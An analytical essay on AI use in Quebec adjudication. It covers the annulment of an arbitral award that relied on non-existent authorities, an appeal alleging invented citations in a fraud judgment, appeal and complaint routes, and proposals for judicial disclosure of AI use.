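Researchers could test both safeguards by giving sitting judges the same file from an invented case with fairly balanced evidence. The file might contain a 60-page transcript and a few exhibits from a lawsuit like Roy's. One group would get only the file. The other judges would also get one of three summaries, all the same length and accurate in every sentence. One summary would leave out three facts that help the plaintiff, another would leave out three that help the bakery, and the third would include all six.

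Each judge would decide who is liable, divide the fault in percentages and write short reasons. The software would record how long each judge worked and which pages they opened. If the two groups with slanted summaries reached the same results, that would suggest judges can correct for what a summary leaves out. If their results differed, the size of the difference would show how much the summaries had influenced the decisions. The page records would show whether judges who checked more pages were less affected.

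Half the judges with summaries would read the file and write down a provisional view before seeing the summary, as step 7 of the annex suggests, and the other half would start with the summary. The researchers could also give some judges a tight deadline, since time pressure strengthened anchoring in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how a judge's response to an algorithm's advice depends partly on how researchers set up the experiment. For instance, a judge who found a planted omission in one file would read the next summary with suspicion, so each judge should decide only one case. The researchers would also have to describe the study in general terms beforehand and explain the omissions afterwards.

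The main obstacle is finding enough judges. If half of one group found for Roy and 70% of the other did, researchers would need about 93 judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Two groups of that size would require nearly all of the Superior Court's roughly 200 judges. Comparing percentages of fault would probably require fewer, and the Council could invite judges from across the country.

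The Pakistani experiment shows that a judiciary can recruit participants on this scale when its leaders want an answer. If judges who first wrote down their own view resisted a slanted summary and the others did not, Quebec's courts would have good reason to move step 7 from the optional annex to the imperative conditions.

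## What follows when AI errors reach a decision

A losing party can catch an invented precedent more easily than an omission in a summary, because the precedent appears in the reasons, where anyone can look it up. Parties in two Quebec cases checked the precedents cited in the decisions against them. In one case, a judge annulled an arbitrator's award. The other case is an appeal against a judge's decision. Invented precedents are much less likely to win an appeal than to get an award annulled.

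### The fraud judgment under appeal

The decision *La Presse* reported on in March 2026 was a Superior Court judgment worth more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. According to National's *Where's the source for this?*, the defendants are appealing and allege that the judge cited Supreme Court of Canada decisions that do not exist. No ruling on the appeal seems to have been reported so far.

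As CBA National points out, nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, although some commentators state it as fact. It is plausible, since some of the court's judges were already using AI tools on their own. But the references could also have come from a law clerk or from a document that a party filed. *L'IA et les tribunaux* (Vernier, 2026) reports that Chief Justice Paquette described court files full of false citations. A judge who copied one of those citations without checking it would make the same error.

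The origin of the citations hardly matters for much of the appeal, because applying a rule that does not exist is an error of law, whoever invented the case. It does matter for the more serious accusation that the judge let someone or something else do the judging. A month after the *La Presse* story, a Superior Court judge had to rule on the same kind of accusation against an arbitrator.

### An award with five false authorities

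An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties choose instead of going to court. In this dispute, a Montreal care home sought about $1.2 million from the public health authority, now part of Santé Québec, for places it had kept available between 2019 and 2022. The national agreement governing the home's contract allowed it 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. The authority refused to pay in 2021, and the home's association gave notice in August 2024.

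The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. The home and its association then looked up the authorities he had cited. Justice Martin Sheehan reviews them in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Nobody could find the article that Jeanniot attributed to a legal scholar. He also cited three court decisions under reference numbers that belonged to unrelated cases. The publisher SOQUIJ confirmed that the fifth authority, an arbitration award about a hospital, did not exist.

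Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* counts six problem authorities instead of five. The sixth is a real labour tribunal decision with a number similar to the hospital award's. It concerned a 30-day limit set by the Labour Code, so it would not have supported Jeanniot's point about time limits in contracts either.

### How Sheehan reasoned from false citations to delegation

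A Quebec court can annul an award only on the grounds listed in the Code of Civil Procedure, and a mistake of law is not one of them. As Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains, an application to annul is not an appeal. Sheehan therefore rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was illegal, since the award would have stood even if Jeanniot had misread the law.

The home's other argument was that Jeanniot had not followed the agreed procedure, because he had delegated part of his decision to AI. Sheehan accepted it in seven steps:

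1. Using AI is not a listed ground for annulment, but failing to follow the arbitration procedure is. A breach counts if it is important and puts the integrity of the process in question.
2. The parties chose their arbitrator, in this case from a list of ten names, so they were entitled to a decision by that person. A breach can happen during deliberation as well as at the hearing.
3. Writing reasons is part of deciding. People often discover that their first impression was wrong when they try to justify it.
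4. An arbitrator must keep deliberations secret and not discuss the case with outsiders, so that the award reflects the arbitrator's opinion alone.
5. The arbitrator must therefore write the decision without delegating it. Help from researchers, clerks and translators is acceptable if the arbitrator stays responsible for the writing and nobody else takes it over.
6. All the authorities that supported Jeanniot's own analysis were non-existent. (The other cases in the award appeared only where he summarized the parties' positions.) It was therefore more likely than not that he had delegated his authority and given up reviewing the result.
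7. The false authorities were central to his reasoning, and a party could reasonably think that checking them would have led him to reconsider. The breach had therefore probably had an important effect on the outcome.

Santé Québec argued that, without an expert witness, nobody could find that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities, and that the reference numbers led to the wrong cases. Santé Québec also cited Federal Court rulings that upheld immigration decisions made with Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays an applicant's file. Those rulings did not help Santé Québec, because the evidence in them showed that an immigration officer had made the decision.

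The sixth step is the weakest. Five invented authorities are very strong evidence that nobody checked them and good evidence that a language model produced them, but they do not show that the model determined the outcome. Jeanniot could have decided on his own that the notice was late and then asked a chatbot for cases to support him. Sheehan's third step mostly answers this objection. If writing the reasons is how a decision-maker tests a conclusion, someone who leaves the writing to a chatbot has skipped part of the decision, even if they reached the conclusion first.

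Administrative Law Matters calls the case "a basic sub-delegation issue" and a warning to anyone who decides disputes. It says AI generated significant portions of the award, but Sheehan never determined how much.

What Jeanniot had said was also close to real law. In 2012, Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld a construction contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days, and Sheehan cited that decision himself when he rejected the argument about the time limit. Jeanniot's award might have stood if he had found that decision. But an arbitrator in another dispute had decided the same question the opposite way, so a new arbitrator could decide either way.

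Sheehan ordered the parties to choose that new arbitrator within 60 days. He also awarded legal costs. The losing side normally pays these, so Santé Québec would pay even though it had not invented anything. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that adjudicators who outsource their reasoning are liable for the model's mistakes, but Sheehan did not rule that or order Jeanniot to pay anything.

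### Why a judge's decision is harder to undo

Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026) describes the ruling as the first in Canada on the use of AI by a decision-maker rather than a party. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) extends its guidance to judicial decisions. The duty not to delegate applies to judges, and Sheehan quoted the Canadian Judicial Council on this point. But he left open what the remedy would be, noting that a court hearing an appeal might uphold a decision despite a procedural breach if the decision contained no error.

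| | Arbitration award | Superior Court judgment |
|---|---|---|
| How a party challenges it | Application to annul, on a closed list of grounds | Appeal |
| Time limit | Three months | Usually 30 days in civil cases |
| A mistake of law | Not enough | Enough, if it affected the result |
| Starting point | The person the parties chose must decide personally | Courts presume that the judge did so |
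| If real law supports the result | A court can still annul the award | The appeal court can uphold the judgment |

A court may annul an arbitrator's award for citing an imaginary case, but not for misreading a real one. A judge's decision may be overturned on appeal for misreading a real case, but it may well be upheld if the judge cited an imaginary case for a rule that turns out to be correct.

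#### What *Cojocaru* requires

The clearest example of the presumption in favour of judges is *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013 SCC 30). A boy had suffered brain damage at birth, and his family sued the hospital and its staff. The trial judge found for the family and awarded about $4 million. He had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the family's written submissions, without saying so.

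British Columbia's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because of the copying. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, holding that the party attacking the judgment needs evidence that would persuade a reasonable, informed person that the judge did not think about the issues and decide them independently. Extensive copying without attribution is poor practice, but it did not prove a lack of independent thought in this case, because the trial judge had written some of the analysis himself and had not accepted everything the family argued.

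The Supreme Court then reviewed the merits. It upheld the finding against one doctor, for not properly informing the mother of the risks. It overturned the findings against the other defendants because the trial judge had made mistakes about the evidence and the law, not because of the copying.

Lee thinks a judgment that rests on a hallucinated case is unlikely to survive an appeal, because the legal principle may be wrong and, even if it is right, the judge adopted it without checking the source. She adds that inadequate reasons can themselves lead to a new trial, but that appeal courts read reasons generously and in the context of the whole record. If 321 copied paragraphs were not enough to overturn the judgment in *Cojocaru*, two or three false citations in a long judgment probably aren't either, unless the outcome depended on them.

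An important difference is that the trial judge in *Cojocaru* copied from submissions that the other side had read and answered in open court, whereas nobody had a chance to answer a chatbot's output. Sheehan quotes an Ontario judge, Justice Myers, who wrote that a decision based on fake laws would be "an outrageous miscarriage of justice". An appeal court could reasonably be less forgiving of invented law than of copied prose, and the fraud appeal may let Quebec's Court of Appeal decide the question.

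The defendants should probably leave AI out of their argument in that appeal. They can show an error of law by proving only that the cases do not exist and that the rule attributed to those cases is wrong. They would need much more to show that the judge did not decide independently, such as false authorities on every central issue, as in Jeanniot's award, or reasons that ignore their main defence.

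### What a losing party can find out

The parties to an arbitration have three months to apply for annulment. Jeanniot gave his award on 8 August 2025, and the care home and its association filed their applications on 5 and 6 November, just days before the deadline. A party who loses a civil case in the Superior Court usually has only 30 days to appeal. A party without a lawyer would need a lot of patience to check every citation in a long judgment in that time.

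A party who suspects an AI error in a judgment cannot force the judge to explain it, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in *MacKeigan v. Hickman* (1989) that nobody can compel a judge to testify about how or why the judge reached a decision. Members of administrative tribunals have weaker protection. In *Tremblay v. Quebec* (1992), the same court allowed questions about a tribunal's deliberations where a party has good reason to believe that the process was unfair. A false citation in a tribunal's decision might well be a good enough reason to question its members.

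Secrecy also covers the evidence that Quebec's guidelines ask judges to create. Step 7 of Annex A suggests that judges keep a record of the analysis they did before opening the tool. That record could show that a judge had thought independently, but the losing party has no right to see it. In step 8, judges only imagine explaining their use of AI to a colleague or the public. A judge who is comfortable with chatbots will find this test easy to pass, whatever a litigant would have thought of the explanation.

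Better tools will also make invented citations rarer, and these are usually the only sign of AI use that a losing party can see. If a judge let a research assistant connected to a real legal database decide a case, the reasons would cite real cases and the losing party would find nothing wrong with the citations. The judge would still have broken the guidelines' ban on delegation, as seriously as a judge who let ChatGPT write a decision full of invented cases.

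### Appeals and complaints, court by court

| Court | Where a party can challenge the decision | Who handles complaints about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal courts | Superior Court, for most offences | Conseil de la magistrature du Québec |
| Court of Québec, small claims | No appeal; judicial review by the Superior Court in limited cases | Conseil de la magistrature du Québec |
| Court of Québec, other civil cases | Court of Appeal, sometimes with permission | Conseil de la magistrature du Québec |
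| Superior Court | Court of Appeal, sometimes with permission | Canadian Judicial Council |
| Court of Appeal | Supreme Court of Canada, usually with permission | Canadian Judicial Council |

Small claims litigants have the least protection from these errors. They normally have no lawyer to check the citations, and they cannot appeal if they find a false one. Judicial review can correct a serious unfairness, but it requires a new case in a higher court, and the legal fees may exceed the sum in dispute.

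A complaint is free, but it cannot change the judgment. Both councils deal with judges' conduct, and a wrong decision is normally a matter for appeal. Citing a non-existent case could be misconduct or simply an error. One false reference copied from a lawyer's brief looks like an ordinary mistake, but a judge who had a chatbot write the reasons and never read the cases has arguably failed in the basic duty of diligence.

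In its account of complaints for 2024, the Canadian Judicial Council mentions important changes to the process in 2023. Since then, a review panel has been able to reprimand a judge, require an apology or order further training without starting removal proceedings. Training would be a sensible response to careless use of AI. Removal is very rare because it needs a vote of both houses of Parliament.

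Quebec's council, the Conseil de la magistrature du Québec, has fewer options. It can reprimand a judge or recommend that the justice minister begin removal proceedings in the Court of Appeal. Two signatories of the guidelines have roles in its work. Chief Judge Henri Richard of the Court of Québec presides over the council, as he notes in its *Rapport portant sur les activités de formation et de perfectionnement des juges* (2026). Nathalie Duchesne, the chief municipal judge, chaired the panel of judges, a lawyer and a lay member that produced the council's *Rapport d'enquête* (2026) on a complaint about a small claims judge. She signed the guidelines four days after the date of that report.

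Quebec's courts call the guidelines recommendations, so breaching them is not automatically misconduct. But a judge who ignored them would find it hard to convince either judicial council that no one had explained the risk.

A complaint also gives the judge a chance to respond, so it is one of the few ways to get an explanation. Another is through the chief justice. Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia, who dealt with one of Canada's first cases of invented citations in 2024, told National that a case like the fraud judgment would normally go through the leadership of the court concerned. A chief justice can ask a colleague what happened but cannot rewrite the decision and does not have to tell the parties the answer.

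### Two American judges who explained

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company. His opinion contained invented quotations and misreported case outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

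At first, neither judge gave a full explanation, and Wingate referred only to clerical errors. Senator Charles Grassley then wrote to both. In their replies, published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with a draft. Both said the documents had gone out before the usual checks. Neals adopted a written AI policy. Wingate added a second review of each draft and had his staff attach a printed copy of every case cited.

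The withdrawals repaired the damage within days, far faster than an appeal could. This was possible because both cases were at an early stage and still under the judges' control. After giving a final judgment, a Quebec judge can generally correct only slips, such as typing or arithmetic errors, so the defendants in the fraud case have to go to the Court of Appeal.

Both errors also came from staff, whom Quebec's guidelines don't cover. The public learned about the AI only because a senator asked. A rule made by the courts would be a safer way to hold judges accountable, because a politician who can demand explanations of one judge's working methods can also use that power against a judge whose rulings he dislikes.

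### Whether judges should have to disclose

Fairness is the strongest argument for disclosure. Sheehan quotes the old maxim that the person who decides a case must hear the parties. If an AI tool supplied part of the reasoning, the parties had no chance to answer it, and without disclosure they don't know there was anything to answer. A party who knew AI had summarized an expert's report could compare the summary in the judgment with the report and raise a specific omission on appeal.

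Disclosure would also bring what courts demand of judges closer to what they demand of litigants. In August 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal ordered a man to pay his ex-wife $1,000 for filing four invented cases, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026). A litigant harmed by an invented case in a judgment gets no such payment from the judge.

One objection is that even a short statement would expose part of the deliberation. This is not very convincing for a sentence such as "a tool prepared the chronology in paragraphs 4 to 12", which reveals nothing about how the judge weighed the evidence. The more serious concern is that a losing party would then want to see the judge's instructions to the tool, which could reveal a great deal about the deliberation.

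Another objection is that judges already get undisclosed help. Sheehan accepts researchers, clerks and translators without suggesting that anyone must disclose their help, and the Council relies on the same comparison. But making up cases is a known risk with chatbots, whereas it would be a scandal if a clerk did it.

The most difficult objection to general declarations is that a judge who had let a chatbot write the analysis would have to confess to a breach, whereas a judge who had followed the guidelines would willingly disclose using AI to correct a paragraph. Declarations would therefore mostly report harmless uses, and readers might wrongly assume that a judgment without one was written without AI. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, would avoid the problem by keeping AI out of reasons altogether. A ban is simpler to state than a disclosure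 rule, but a party would have just as much trouble finding out whether a judge had obeyed it.

So a general duty to disclose would probably protect the parties less than its supporters hope. Two narrower duties look more useful. The first would require judges to disclose AI use whenever generated text stays in the published reasons, which the guidelines allow for descriptive passages, or whenever a tool did something that could affect the result. The second would require the court, when someone shows that a judgment cites a non-existent authority, to explain publicly within a few weeks where the citation came from. Neals and Wingate did this without revealing how they had weighed the arguments. Under the second duty, the defendants in the fraud case would know by now whether the error came from a chatbot, a clerk or a bad reference in someone's brief.

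Catching the error before the judgment comes out would be more effective than either duty. Masuhara asks parties for the full text of the decisions they rely on, along with the names and citations, because anyone who has to produce a case will soon discover if it does not exist. Courts could apply the same rule to themselves by having someone open every authority in a draft before the judge signs it. The reference numbers for the three court decisions in Jeanniot's award all led to other cases, so a few minutes on CanLII would have exposed the errors.
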